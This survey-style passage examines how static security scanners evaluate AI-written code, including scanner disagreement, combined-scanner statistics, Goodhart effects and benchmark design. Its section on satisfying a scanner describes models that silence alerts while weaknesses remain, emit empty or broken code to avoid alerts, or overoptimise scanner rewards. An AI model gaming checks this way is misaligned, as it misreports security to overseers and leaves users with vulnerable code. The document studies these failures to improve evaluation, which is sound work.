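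Different tools can lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI-written code is worse than human code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs by three models with human solutions. The static analyser Cppcheck flagged 33–46% of the AI-written programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones. Clang-Tidy, another static analyser, flagged 28–34% of the AI-written programs and 59% of the human ones. The study's data don't explain why Clang-Tidy flagged so much human code. But sanitizers, which watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults, flagged the AI-written programs 3.6 times as often as the human ones.

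### Why scanners disagree

Scanners can report only what they have rules for. In Shahid and colleagues' study, Snyk Code had 31 rules for C and C++, and CodeShield had 23. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) checked code for MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types, using CodeQL for the types it covered and GPT-4o for the rest. A model's total in such a study depends partly on which detector handles the mistakes the model tends to make.

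Two tools that are said to detect the same weakness may find different instances of it. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) ran several C and C++ analysers on the same military software. All of them were said to detect buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. But their results differed, even for `strcpy`, a C function notorious for copying text without checking that it fits. The most rigorous tool, IKOS, missed a memory leak that Clang-Tidy found.

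Some of the largest gaps probably come from how the tools treat data flow. BigCodeBench tasks call for single functions, and when a function is alone in its file, as `look_up` is, CodeQL finds no path to it from outside input. This is probably a major reason why CodeQL passed nearly everything. Passing such a function is an error only if a developer later connects it to outside input.

Users' settings also change the results, so Bandit scores from two studies may not measure the same thing. Lunghi and colleagues filtered Bandit's alerts by severity and by Bandit's own confidence rating, and counted Semgrep alerts only if they were errors or warnings. But when they ran PromSec, they let it use Bandit's unfiltered output, as PromSec's designers had. A program could therefore count as clean in the final results while PromSec was still trying to improve it.

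Some tools need code that compiles, and AI-written code often doesn't. CodeQL has to compile C and C++ programs before it can analyse them, and in Shahid and colleagues' study it skipped files that were empty, contained syntax errors or used unsupported libraries. Gemini, Llama2 and CodeLlama had the most skipped files. Shahid and colleagues divided the number of flagged files by all the files a model had generated, so skipped files counted as unflagged and lowered the model's rate. Llama2's low rate of 10% may be partly due to this. In *The Illusion of Safety*, the static analysers covered all 8,918 programs, but the sanitizers could run only the 4,962 that compiled and came with test inputs, so the two kinds of tool were applied to different samples.

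Incomplete code also causes problems for tools that can parse it. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested static analysis on code fragments cut from larger programs. Recall was 6.3% for command injection and about 1.4% for null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing. A scanner that needs context may do well on a whole project but find almost nothing in a fragment, while one that matches patterns in single lines is affected much less.

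Finally, toolmakers disagree about what deserves an alert. CodeQL's most common findings in Shahid and colleagues' study were CWE-252 and CWE-253, which concern programs that ignore a function's return value or check it wrongly. CodeQL reported 44 instances of CWE-252 in GPT-3.5's files under the plain instruction. Snyk Code never reported either type. The alert is reasonable, since a program that ignores a failed read may go on to use garbage data, but many programmers would call this sloppiness rather than a security flaw.

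Toolmakers also label similar flaws differently. For faults in handling memory buffers, CodeQL mostly used CWE-120, CWE-787 and CWE-805, Snyk Code used CWE-122, and CodeShield mostly used the broader CWE-119. A single CodeQL query can also have several CWE numbers. CWE-22, 23, 36 and 73 have the same count as one another in each of the 20 sets of files, which suggests that one query produced all four. Counting CWE types therefore exaggerates both how much CodeQL found and how much the tools' findings differed.

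### What happens when researchers combine scanners

Researchers often respond by running more than one tool. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), for instance, pairs Bandit with CodeQL to rely less on either. The benefit depends on how the researchers merge the results and on whether the tools make the same mistakes.

Firouzi and Ghafari report what happens if a program counts as flagged only when CodeQL and Semgrep both flag it. Recall is 0.30 and precision 0.76, compared with 0.34 and 0.67 for CodeQL alone. They don't give figures for the opposite rule, which accepts an alert from either tool, but these follow by inclusion and exclusion. Adding the two tools' recall counts their shared hits twice, so the shared part has to come off once:

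$$r_{\text{either}} = r_{\text{CodeQL}} + r_{\text{Semgrep}} - r_{\text{both}} = 0.34 + 0.54 - 0.30 = 0.58$$

The same calculation gives about 241 false alarms. With 244 hits, precision is about 0.50. The either-tool rule's recall is four percentage points higher than Semgrep's alone, and its precision is about two points lower.

The gain is small because the tools mostly found the same programs. Semgrep flagged about 126 of the 143 insecure programs that CodeQL flagged, so the two overlapped on 0.30 of all insecure programs. If their hits had been independent, the overlap would have been 0.34 × 0.54, or about 0.18, and the either-tool rule would have reached a recall of 0.70.

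These figures are also enough to sort the 1,080 programs by both verdicts at once, though the counts are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

| CodeQL | Semgrep | Insecure | Secure | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 126 | 40 | 76% |
| Flagged | Passed | 17 | 31 | 35% |
| Passed | Flagged | 101 | 170 | 37% |
| Passed | Passed | 177 | 418 | 30% |

Alerts from both scanners were good evidence that a program was insecure. An alert from only one was almost uninformative, because those programs were about as likely to be insecure as the average program in the sample (39%). Programs that passed both scanners were still insecure 30% of the time, the same as when Semgrep was used alone, so adding CodeQL gave practically no extra assurance that code without alerts was secure.

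How much a second alert is worth can be written in terms of odds. If scanner A has already flagged a program, an alert from scanner B multiplies the odds that the program is insecure by

$$\frac{r_{B|A}}{f_{B|A}}$$

Here $r_{B|A}$ is the share of A's hits that B also flags, and $f_{B|A}$ is the share of A's false alarms that B also flags. Semgrep flagged 88% of CodeQL's hits and 56% of its false alarms, so its agreement raised the odds that a CodeQL alert was correct by a factor of about 1.6. A Semgrep alert by itself raises the odds by a similar factor, 1.7. So although the overlap between the two tools reduced their combined recall, it made their agreement only slightly weaker as evidence.

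Bandit and Semgrep are a much worse pair. They share rules for the patterns that dominate Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, namely calls to `eval` (which runs text as code), the `pickle` module (which can run code hidden in a stored file), shell commands and XML parsing. On RiskyPy, 10.0% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs worked and passed Semgrep. The figure was also 10.0% for Bandit and for both scanners together, which is possible only if they passed exactly the same working programs. Both therefore flagged the same 189 of the 211 working programs and passed the other 22. The independent judge rated 99 of the 189 as secure, and by its ratings the scanners were right about only 106 of the 211, about half. Once Semgrep had flagged a working program, an alert from Bandit did not change the odds that it was insecure.

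The same two scanners can also disagree sharply. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 34.1% of DeepSeek's applications and Bandit flagged 0.8%. The gap arose because Semgrep's most frequent alert there concerned the required network setting, while Bandit almost never raised an alert at the chosen thresholds. High agreement between tools may therefore simply mean that the sample contains many patterns for which both have the same rule.

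Scanners can all miss the same faults, even when many are used together. *Broken by Default* (2026) analysed 250 AI-written programs with a tool called COBALT. For 90 of its findings, an automated solver produced numbers that trigger the fault, such as an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space provided to store it. This proves that the arithmetic can go wrong, but not necessarily that an attacker can supply those numbers. The industry tools together missed 88 of the 90. A Semgrep rule flagged the other two only because the same code used the C function `strcat`. No tool detected the overflow itself, but a study that only counts flagged programs would have recorded two detections.

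Tools that work in different ways complement each other better. *Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (2024) combined three scanners for programs that run on a blockchain. Their individual recall was 72.0%, 36.2% and 34.9%. If their detections had been independent, the combined recall would have been 88.4%. It was 91.5%, so each scanner tended to find what the others missed. But the combined precision was 2.67%, or about 36 false alarms for every real vulnerability. A majority vote raised precision to 36.1% but cut recall to 6.9%. No rule for merging the alerts gave both good precision and good recall.

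A static analyser and a language model may be a more useful pair. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 applications. Snyk Code found 89 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, found 85. Each found some that the other missed, and together they found everything that any comparable set-up found. The AI reviews were especially useful for logic flaws and flaws that span several files. Snyk designed the benchmark, and each vulnerability in it has a traceable path from source to sink, which is what Snyk Code looks for, so Snyk Code's lead of four is weak evidence that it is the better detector. The finding that the two complement each other is more credible, partly because the AI reviews found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were in neither Snyk Code's results nor the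 benchmark's list.

Combining scanners does not make a score neutral. To measure overall security, Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if none of their three scanners flagged it, so a false alarm from any one scanner makes a program count as insecure. By this rule, the code that CodeQL rated 98.8% secure can be at most 65.4% secure, the figure from Bearer, the strictest scanner. It could be as little as 38.9% secure if no two scanners flagged the same program.

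### What disagreement shows without an independent check

When two scanners answer the same question and give opposite verdicts on a program, one of them is wrong, because the program is either insecure or not. CodeQL flagged 14 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench programs and Bearer flagged 395, so they must have disagreed on at least 381. Each disagreement means an error by one scanner, so at least one of the two was wrong about 191 programs or more, roughly one in six, though the comparison cannot show which. But if Bearer's rules are meant to catch any outdated cryptography while CodeQL's are meant to catch exploitable flaws, the scanners are answering different questions and both may be right by their own standards.

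Agreement between scanners sets no such limit on their errors, as the RiskyPy programs show. The true figure can also lie outside the range of the scanners' scores. Of the 42 programs that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL passed 95%, Bandit 88% and Bearer 64%, but only half were secure. Averaging the three scores, or treating their spread as a margin of error, would have missed the true figure.

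Another idea is to estimate the number of missed weaknesses from the overlap between tools. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in this way: they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, with the false alarms already removed by hand, the method multiplies the two tools' hits and divides by the hits they share:

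$$\frac{143 \times 227}{126} \approx 258$$

The labels show that 421 programs were insecure. The estimate is far too low because it assumes that the two scanners' detections are independent, when both scanners tended to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones.

Disagreement between CodeQL and Semgrep did not help locate insecure programs. The two scanners gave opposite verdicts on about 319 of the 1,080 programs. A team with limited time that checked only those would find 118 insecure programs (37%), slightly fewer than expected from a random sample of the same size. It would miss the 177 insecure programs that both scanners passed. Reviewers who want to know what the scanners miss have to include some programs that no scanner flagged.

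## What it means to satisfy a scanner without removing a weakness

Scanners miss many insecure programs even when the model that wrote them never received an alert. A model that rewrites code in response to alerts, or is rewarded in training for programs that raise none, may also, for example, delete the risky feature or change the code so that the alert disappears but the weakness stays. People often call all of this "gaming the scanner", but the phrase covers at least five different cases, and each takes different evidence to establish.

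### Five things called gaming

A blind spot is a weakness that the scanner doesn't report, in code that nobody has adjusted to suit the scanner. To establish one, an independent check must find the weakness and a scan of the same program must raise no alert for it. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a program that takes a login token from a web request and decodes it with Python's `pickle` module, which lets an attacker send a token that runs code on the server. CodeQL raised no alert, but Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program. A model trained with SVEN wrote it, and Tessa and colleagues hypothesise that such training may teach models to mask weaknesses instead of avoiding them. The example supports only the simpler explanation, a blind spot, because they don't compare the program with what the model wrote before the training.

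In empty compliance, the alert disappears because the program no longer does its job, although a secure and working version was possible. The evidence is functional tests that the earlier version passes and the later one fails, along with a known secure solution. Dai and colleagues describe a working file-creation program, written by a DeepSeek model, with three lines open to path traversal. When they applied CodeGuard+, which steers a model towards secure code as it writes, the model produced only the imports and the function's opening line, leaving a scanner nothing to flag. Other outputs repeated the word "task" or had nothing to do with the request. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in training, where the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure.

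Silencing occurs when a change clears an alert and the program still works but remains insecure. In the strict sense, the remaining weakness is the one the alert reported. To show this, researchers need both versions of the program, functional tests that both pass, and an attack on that weakness that succeeds against both. As with a blind spot, the scanner misses the weakness in the final version, but it flagged the weakness in the earlier version.

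Overcompliance means breaking the program by obeying an alert that contradicts the task. The evidence for it has to include the task description, which must require the behaviour that the rule forbids. The model must also have removed that behaviour after the alert, and the program must fail because of the removal. Empty compliance also leaves a broken program, but in that case the model could have cleared the alert and still done the task.

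Overoptimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, so no single program can demonstrate it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a small model trained with a reward from a static analyser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which would miss a stall: the score must go up from one step to the next while independently measured quality goes down. Under either definition, researchers have to repeat the independent check at several points in training, on tasks that the model has not trained on, and they should run the scanner on those tasks too. If the scanner's score rises only on the training tasks, the model may have memorised them, which is ordinary overfitting and little evidence about the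 scanner.

### Outcome classes for individual alerts

Lunghi and colleagues classify what happens after an alert. A model writes each program twice, once without Semgrep and once with Semgrep's alerts added to its prompt. For each rule that interrupted the second version at least once, the researchers compare the two programs and assign the first outcome in this table that fits.

| Outcome | Condition |
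|---|---|
| Did nothing | The rule still raises an alert on the final program, or the version written without the scanner was already secure |
| Broke | The version written without the scanner works, and the one written with it does not |
| Already broken | The version written without the scanner does not work |
| Silenced | The alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure |
| Solved | The alert is gone, and the program works and is secure |

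The verdicts on function and security apply to the whole program. Suppose a program had one alert about its XML parser and another about a call to `eval`, and the model cleared both. If the change to `eval` broke the program, both rules would normally count as "broke". If the program still worked but any weakness remained, both would count as "silenced". Lunghi and colleagues therefore treat the rates of "broke" and "silenced" as upper bounds and the rate of "solved" as a lower bound. They also caution that "silenced" does not necessarily mean the vulnerability was hidden. The label can apply even when the alert was false and the insecurity came from elsewhere in the program.

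Because of the order of the rows, the outcome is "did nothing" whenever the version written without the scanner was already secure, even if acting on the alert broke the program. So the "broke" rate may understate how many working programs broke because of the alerts, even though it may also overstate how often a particular rule caused the damage.

### Cases that are hard to classify

BaxBench requires the network address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines, and Semgrep flags it. A model that follows the alert typically switches to an address that only the same machine can reach, which is overcompliance. The same change would be a sensible precaution for a program that runs only on a developer's laptop. A reviewer who saw only the code could not tell the two situations apart.

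The outcome classes miss much of this damage. Although the models were instructed to put the task first, they removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the version written without the scanner worked. The published counts for this rule list only 38 cases as "broke" and none as "silenced" or "solved". At least 41 of the removals must therefore be counted as "did nothing", presumably because no attack had succeeded against the original application. Measuring overcompliance requires counting the removals directly.

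A second difficulty arises when a program has more than one weakness. Suppose a program parses XML unsafely and also lets any user open any other user's files, but the scanner reports only the unsafe parsing. The model switches to a safe parser and the program still works, but users can still open each other's files. Lunghi and colleagues' classes would record this as "silenced", although the model removed the weakness that the scanner reported. The missing access check is a blind spot that existed before the repair. Testing each weakness with a separate attack would show that the model fixed the parser, because the attack on it would succeed against the first version and fail against the second. A single verdict on the whole program, such as the one the model judge gives for RiskyPy, cannot distinguish a true repair from silencing in the strict sense.

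It is also unclear what to conclude when a model writes less risky code because it writes less code. Length alone is poor evidence of whether the model removed a weakness, because a good repair can also shorten a program, for example by replacing a shell command with one call to `os.listdir`. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that discourages large changes in length because empty code would always count as safe. Such a reward could also penalise a legitimate repair that shortens the program.

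The joint rate, which is the share of all tasks for which the model writes a program that both works and is secure, is a better guide than the share of working programs that are secure. Suppose a model produces working programs for 60 of 100 tasks, and 30 of them are secure. After training, it returns an empty function for each of the 30 tasks that it used to solve insecurely. The share of its working programs that are secure rises from 50% to 100%, but the joint rate stays at 30% because the model has only stopped solving those tasks. If instead the shorter programs pass the functional tests and the joint rate rises, the model has found a safer way to do the tasks, unless it dropped a feature that the tests don't cover.

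### Why error rates measured beforehand stop holding

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This is now called Goodhart's law and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. For a scanner, the goal is secure code, the proxy is the absence of alerts, and recall and the false positive rate describe the relationship between them.

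A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far that relationship can shift. Of 1,000 programs, 400 are insecure, a rate close to the 39% in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample. The scanner has a recall of 34% and a false positive rate of 18%, close to what Le and colleagues measured for CodeQL on CWEval. A model then clears every alert but fixes only half of the weaknesses that the scanner correctly flagged. Both the one-half figure and the premise that the model adds no new weaknesses are assumptions.

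| Group | Alerts before | Alerts after | Insecure before | Insecure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, flagged at first | 136 | 0 | 136 | 68 |
| Insecure, missed | 0 | 0 | 264 | 264 |
| Secure, flagged at first | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure, not flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 244 | 0 | 400 | 332 |

The share of programs the scanner flags falls from 24.4% to zero, but the share that are insecure falls only from 40% to 33.2%. Even if the model had fixed every weakness behind a correct alert, 264 programs (26.4%) would still be insecure, because the scanner never flagged them. The model also rewrote 108 secure programs for no benefit, at the risk of breaking them.

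It might seem that a researcher who knows the scanner's error rates could correct for them. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of programs flagged, here called *s*, gives the base rate:

$$b = \frac{s - f}{r - f}$$

Before the repairs, the formula correctly estimates the insecure share as (0.244 − 0.18) / (0.34 − 0.18) = 0.40. After the repairs, it gives an impossible share of −1.125, because it still assumes a recall of 0.34 and a false positive rate of 0.18 when both are zero on the new programs.

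An impossible answer at least shows that something is wrong, but the formula can also give a believable answer that is far off. Suppose the model had cleared only a quarter of the alerts, with the same proportion of correct and false ones, and had again fixed half of the weaknesses behind the correct alerts it cleared. The scanner would flag 18.3% of the programs, and the formula would give an insecure share of 1.9%, when the true share would be 38.3%.

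Choosing among finished programs has a similar effect, even if the model never sees an alert. A team that kept only the 756 programs without alerts would still keep 264 insecure ones (34.9%). Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Their causal variant corresponds to a model editing flagged code in a way that changes the alert but not the weakness. Their extremal variant applies when training leads a model to write kinds of code on which nobody has measured the scanner's error rates.

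Security can still improve when Goodhart's law applies. In the example, it improves by 6.8 percentage points instead of the reported 24.4. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's effect is weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers. The result doesn't carry over directly to a scanner that only passes or fails programs, because such a scanner gives no extreme scores, but it explains why imperfect measures can fail to very different degrees.

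### Evidence that a model learned to satisfy a scanner

A study can support the claim that a model learned to satisfy a scanner only if it used the scanner's results as feedback to the model, as a reward, or to choose which outputs to keep. If the model never received or trained on those results, its insecure programs that pass the scan show only that the scanner misses some weaknesses.

The study also needs an independent check. A second scanner with similar rules is not enough, because it could miss the same weaknesses as the first. A drop in the original scanner's recall is also not enough to show that the model satisfied the scanner without removing weaknesses. In the calculation above, recall would fall to zero even if the model had fixed all 136 flagged weaknesses, because the remaining insecure programs would all be ones the scanner had always missed.

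The last requirement is a comparison without the scanner, using the same model, the same tasks and a similar amount of revision or training. Models change their code whenever they are asked to revise it, and some of those changes clear alerts or break programs by accident. Lunghi and colleagues compare each program with one that the same model wrote for the same task without guidance. They also include Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner. The sign that a model is satisfying the scanner without removing weaknesses would be a large rise, relative to the comparison group, in the share of programs that work and pass the scanner, with a much smaller rise or none in the share that work and pass the independent check.

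Calling a behaviour "learned" implies that it carries over to new tasks, and a model that rewrites one program after one alert may carry nothing over to the next. Researchers can test this by giving the model new tasks with no alerts. What carries over need not be in the model's weights. Wahi reports that a revised prompt, which adopted a model judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. That prompt would have shaped every later answer without any retraining.

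A model can satisfy a scanner without removing a weakness even if it has no intent to deceive. Wahi points out that a process that keeps high-scoring outputs will favour the evaluator's mistakes even if nothing in the process represents them. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one involves an agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies but says that later systems could become capable of them. A gap between the scanner's results and an independent check cannot show whether a current model is deliberately deceiving the scanner, because the gap would look the same either way.

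## Benchmarks that score models by scanner

Researchers began scoring AI-written code with a scanner almost as soon as coding assistants appeared. GitHub released a preview of its assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. By August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) had tested it on 89 incomplete programs, each easy to finish in an insecure way, requesting up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs had the weakness that the incomplete version was meant to provoke.

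Pearce and colleagues' main experiment had 54 scenarios covering 18 of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. CodeQL checked 814 of the resulting programs, and the researchers checked the other 270 by hand because they involved weaknesses CodeQL could not detect, such as missing authentication. Of the 54 scenarios, 28 came from CodeQL's own documentation, so its recall on them was probably higher than it would be elsewhere. The researchers chose CodeQL mainly for its broad coverage, and added that it seemed fair to test one GitHub tool with another.

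The study reports that it checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted and did not check whether the program worked. If a scenario asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code that updated one, the program could still count as secure.

Other researchers, including the StarCoder developers, soon reused the scenarios. SecurityEval (2022) extended the approach to 130 Python tasks covering 75 types of weakness. According to *LLMSecCode* (2024), SecurityEval scores models with Bandit and CodeQL.

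### CyberSecEval and its detector

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Meta benchmark that automates both the writing of tasks and the scoring. It relies on a scanner called the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 CWE types in eight languages. The detector first searches open-source code for lines that break a rule, and each hit becomes a task. The model under test either continues from the ten lines before the hit or responds to a written request that another model generated from the surrounding code. The detector then scans the answer. It flagged 30% of answers on average across seven models from Meta and OpenAI.

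To measure the detector's errors, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand. They report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision leaves only the correct flags, and dividing by the recall adds the misses:

$$0.30 \times \frac{0.96}{0.79} \approx 0.36$$

By these rates, about 36% of the answers were insecure. The detector looks far more accurate here than CodeQL and Semgrep did on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, but every task came from code that the detector had already flagged, so an insecure answer was likely to repeat a pattern for which it had a rule. RiskyPy's selection raised the scanners' recall in the same way. The detector's task is also easier because it looks for insecure coding practices in general, not specific vulnerabilities.

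CyberSecEval does not run the answers, and it checks their quality only with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap from machine translation, which compares each answer with the original code. Models with higher BLEU scores did worse on security, and Bhatt and colleagues suspect that better models also learn more insecure coding practices from their training data. But the detector had flagged the original code, so an answer that closely resembles it will probably contain the flagged line too. Some of this correlation would therefore appear whatever the models had learned.

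Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, found that many tasks require code that the detector flags as insecure, so some answers were marked insecure for following instructions. One task, for example, calls for a C function that fills an array using the standard function `rand()`, which the detector flags. Of the written requests, 23.5% explicitly referred to insecure practices. Removing those requests raised the models' scores by 8.3–13.1%, and deleting comments from the code-completion tasks raised them by 12.2–22.2%.

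Newer benchmarks tend to run the code. *SecCodePLT* (2024) includes test cases for its tasks, though not all of them. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticised CyberSecEval and SecurityEval for unclear task descriptions and for not assessing function and security together. CWEval and BaxBench assess both together. However, *Security of LLM-generated Code* still relied partly on a scanner, CodeQL, in May 2026.

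### Scanner makers that score models

Some scores come from companies that sell the scanner. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) used SonarQube to scan Java programs that five models had written for 4,442 tasks. All three researchers work at Sonar, which makes SonarQube. They asked, among other things, how effectively static analysis identifies defects in AI-written code. But they counted whatever SonarQube reported as a defect, so the study could not show what SonarQube missed or wrongly flagged.

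The main measure is the number of "issues per passing task". For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which passed 77.04% of the tasks that had tests, the calculation is

$$\frac{7{,}225}{0.7704 \times 4{,}442} \approx 2.11$$

The 7,225 issues include those in programs that failed their tests, and the number of passing tasks is an estimate because one of the three task sets was never tested for function. These counts therefore don't support the study's suggestion that a working program had 2.11 issues on average.

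The ranking of the models also depends on whether issues are counted per passing task or per thousand lines of code. OpenCoder-8B, a small model, had the fewest issues per passing task (1.45) but the most per thousand lines (32.5), while Claude Sonnet 4 had the most per passing task and the fewest per thousand lines (19.5). Only about 2% of the issues concerned security, and around 90% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain. Sabra and colleagues say they did not intend to rank the models.

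Veracode, another security company, does rank models. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that Veracode tested more than 100 models with its own product, Veracode Static Analysis, and found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) added 11 models and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with a pass rate of 68%, against an overall average of 56%. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that the average has barely moved from its initial 55%.

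A flat average could mean that models have not become more careful, or that the scanner keeps lowering scores with the same false alarms. Only an independent check could distinguish the two. Veracode (2026) also reports a syntax pass rate of nearly 100%, which shows that the code compiles but not that it works.

Both companies profit if developers decide that AI-written code needs scanning. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but any errors the scanners make carry over into the figures.

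### Security on one dataset, function on another

Researchers who try to make models write safer code have usually tested security on one set of tasks and function on another, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They use this split, which CWEval was built to avoid, because most security task sets have no unit tests, and the exercises that do have them are so simple that nearly every solution is secure.

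Separate scores for security and functionality reveal very little about the joint rate, the share of programs that are both secure and working. Suppose that 90% of a model's programs are secure and 50% work. If both figures describe the same programs, the joint rate must be between 40% and 50%. If they come from different tasks, the joint rate on the security tasks could be anything from 0, where every secure program is broken, to 90%.

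Dai and colleagues tested whether this had happened with four well-known methods, by checking function and security on the same programs.

- SVEN trains a prefix, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the prompt, which steers the model towards secure code. It learns from code labelled as secure or insecure.
- SafeCoder also learns from labelled code, but through fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. Its security data consist of 465 samples covering 23 CWE types in six languages, mixed with ordinary training examples.
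- CodeGuard+ needs no training. It adds security advice to the prompt, and it changes how the model chooses each successive piece of text so that secure code becomes more likely.
- PromSec rewrites the prompt in response to alerts. After each scan, a separate neural network repairs the flagged code, a language model turns the repaired code back into a prompt, and the model writes a new draft from it, up to a set number of attempts.

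Of the four, only PromSec has a scanner in the loop, so only it could show that a model learned from a scanner's alerts, unless a scanner supplied the labels for SVEN's or SafeCoder's training data.

CodeGuard+ falls in between in this experiment. Its inventors wrote its security constraints by hand, but Dai and colleagues chose the constraints for each task based on the CWE types that the scanners had reported in the unmodified model's code. The constraints therefore targeted what the scanners would flag, and the same scanners then scored CodeGuard+.

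### Two measures of secure and working code

One of the two measures Dai and colleagues used, Secure-Pass@k, is the share of generated programs that pass all their unit tests and contain no vulnerabilities. They counted a program as free of vulnerabilities if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all raised no alerts. All the results use one program per task (k = 1), so Secure-Pass@1 is the joint rate, with the three scanners used in place of an independent check.

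Dai and colleagues thought this measure too strict, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. They therefore introduced SAFE@k, which gives partial credit:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \cdot \frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if program *i* raises no alerts and 0 if it raises any, and $c_i$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A scanner-clean program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it passes none. If it passes half, it earns

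$$\frac{e^{0.5}-1}{e-1} = \frac{0.649}{1.718} \approx 0.38$$

The partial credit can reward a model for deleting a feature. A program that does everything the task asks but raises one alert earns 0. If the model removes the flagged feature and half the tests still pass, the score rises to 0.38, although the program no longer solves the task. Secure-Pass@1 would be 0 for both programs.

### What PromSec did to working programs

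The study covers seven models: CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B, StarCoder-1B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Only PromSec could be tested on the two OpenAI models, because the other methods need access to a model's internals. PromSec does not work with StarCoder, which completes code but does not follow instructions. That leaves 21 combinations of method and model. The study ran each one on BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+, which is SecCodePLT with added unit tests. A language model proposed the test inputs, and the reference solutions supplied the correct outputs.

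With GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised the share of programs that Bandit passed from 0.754 to 0.847, but Secure-Pass@1 fell from 0.322 to 0.245. The published rates convert to the following numbers of programs, where a program counts as flagged if any of the three scanners raises an alert.

| Outcome on 1,140 tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | With PromSec | GPT-4o | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
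| Works, no alerts | 367 | 279 | 430 | 406 |
| Works, but has alerts | 212 | 82 | 259 | 121 |
| Does not work | 561 | 779 | 451 | 613 |

With PromSec, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 130 fewer working programs with scanner alerts, but also 88 fewer working programs without alerts. The share of working programs without alerts rose from 63% to 77%. A study that looked only at working programs would therefore have reported an improvement, even though the model solved fewer tasks without triggering alerts.

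*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), the final version of the study, adds significance tests. The fall in Secure-Pass@1 is significant for GPT-3.5-Turbo but not for GPT-4o. Both versions put the fall in SAFE@1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo at 28%, but the published scores fall from 0.4445 to 0.3810, which is 14%.

Attempts to fix Bandit's alerts probably do not explain all the working programs lost with PromSec. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 367 programs that worked and raised no alerts, and PromSec's versions of 115 of them also raised no alerts but did not work. However, PromSec writes its own first draft, and a model often produces a different program on a second attempt. Running the unmodified model twice would show how many programs break by chance alone.

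Across the other models on BigCodeBench, only CodeGuard+ clearly improved Secure-Pass@1, and only for CodeLlama and Mistral. Having information from the scanners in advance may have helped it. For the other three methods, 13 of the 16 combinations of method and model differed significantly from the unmodified model, and the researchers report that these results were worse. On SecCodePLT+, only two of the 21 combinations differed significantly. So few programs work on that benchmark (GPT-4o solved 8.7% of the tasks) that it can hardly detect a difference in Secure-Pass@1.

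### Why the programs broke

Dai and colleagues then sorted some of the broken programs by hand. They took the BigCodeBench tasks on which DeepSeek-Coder's original program had worked but raised an alert, and on which the new program raised none but failed its tests. The published percentages imply that the unmodified model had written 146 working programs with alerts. They also give these counts:

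| What happened | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky code removed | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Meaningless output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still insecure, missed by the scanners | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
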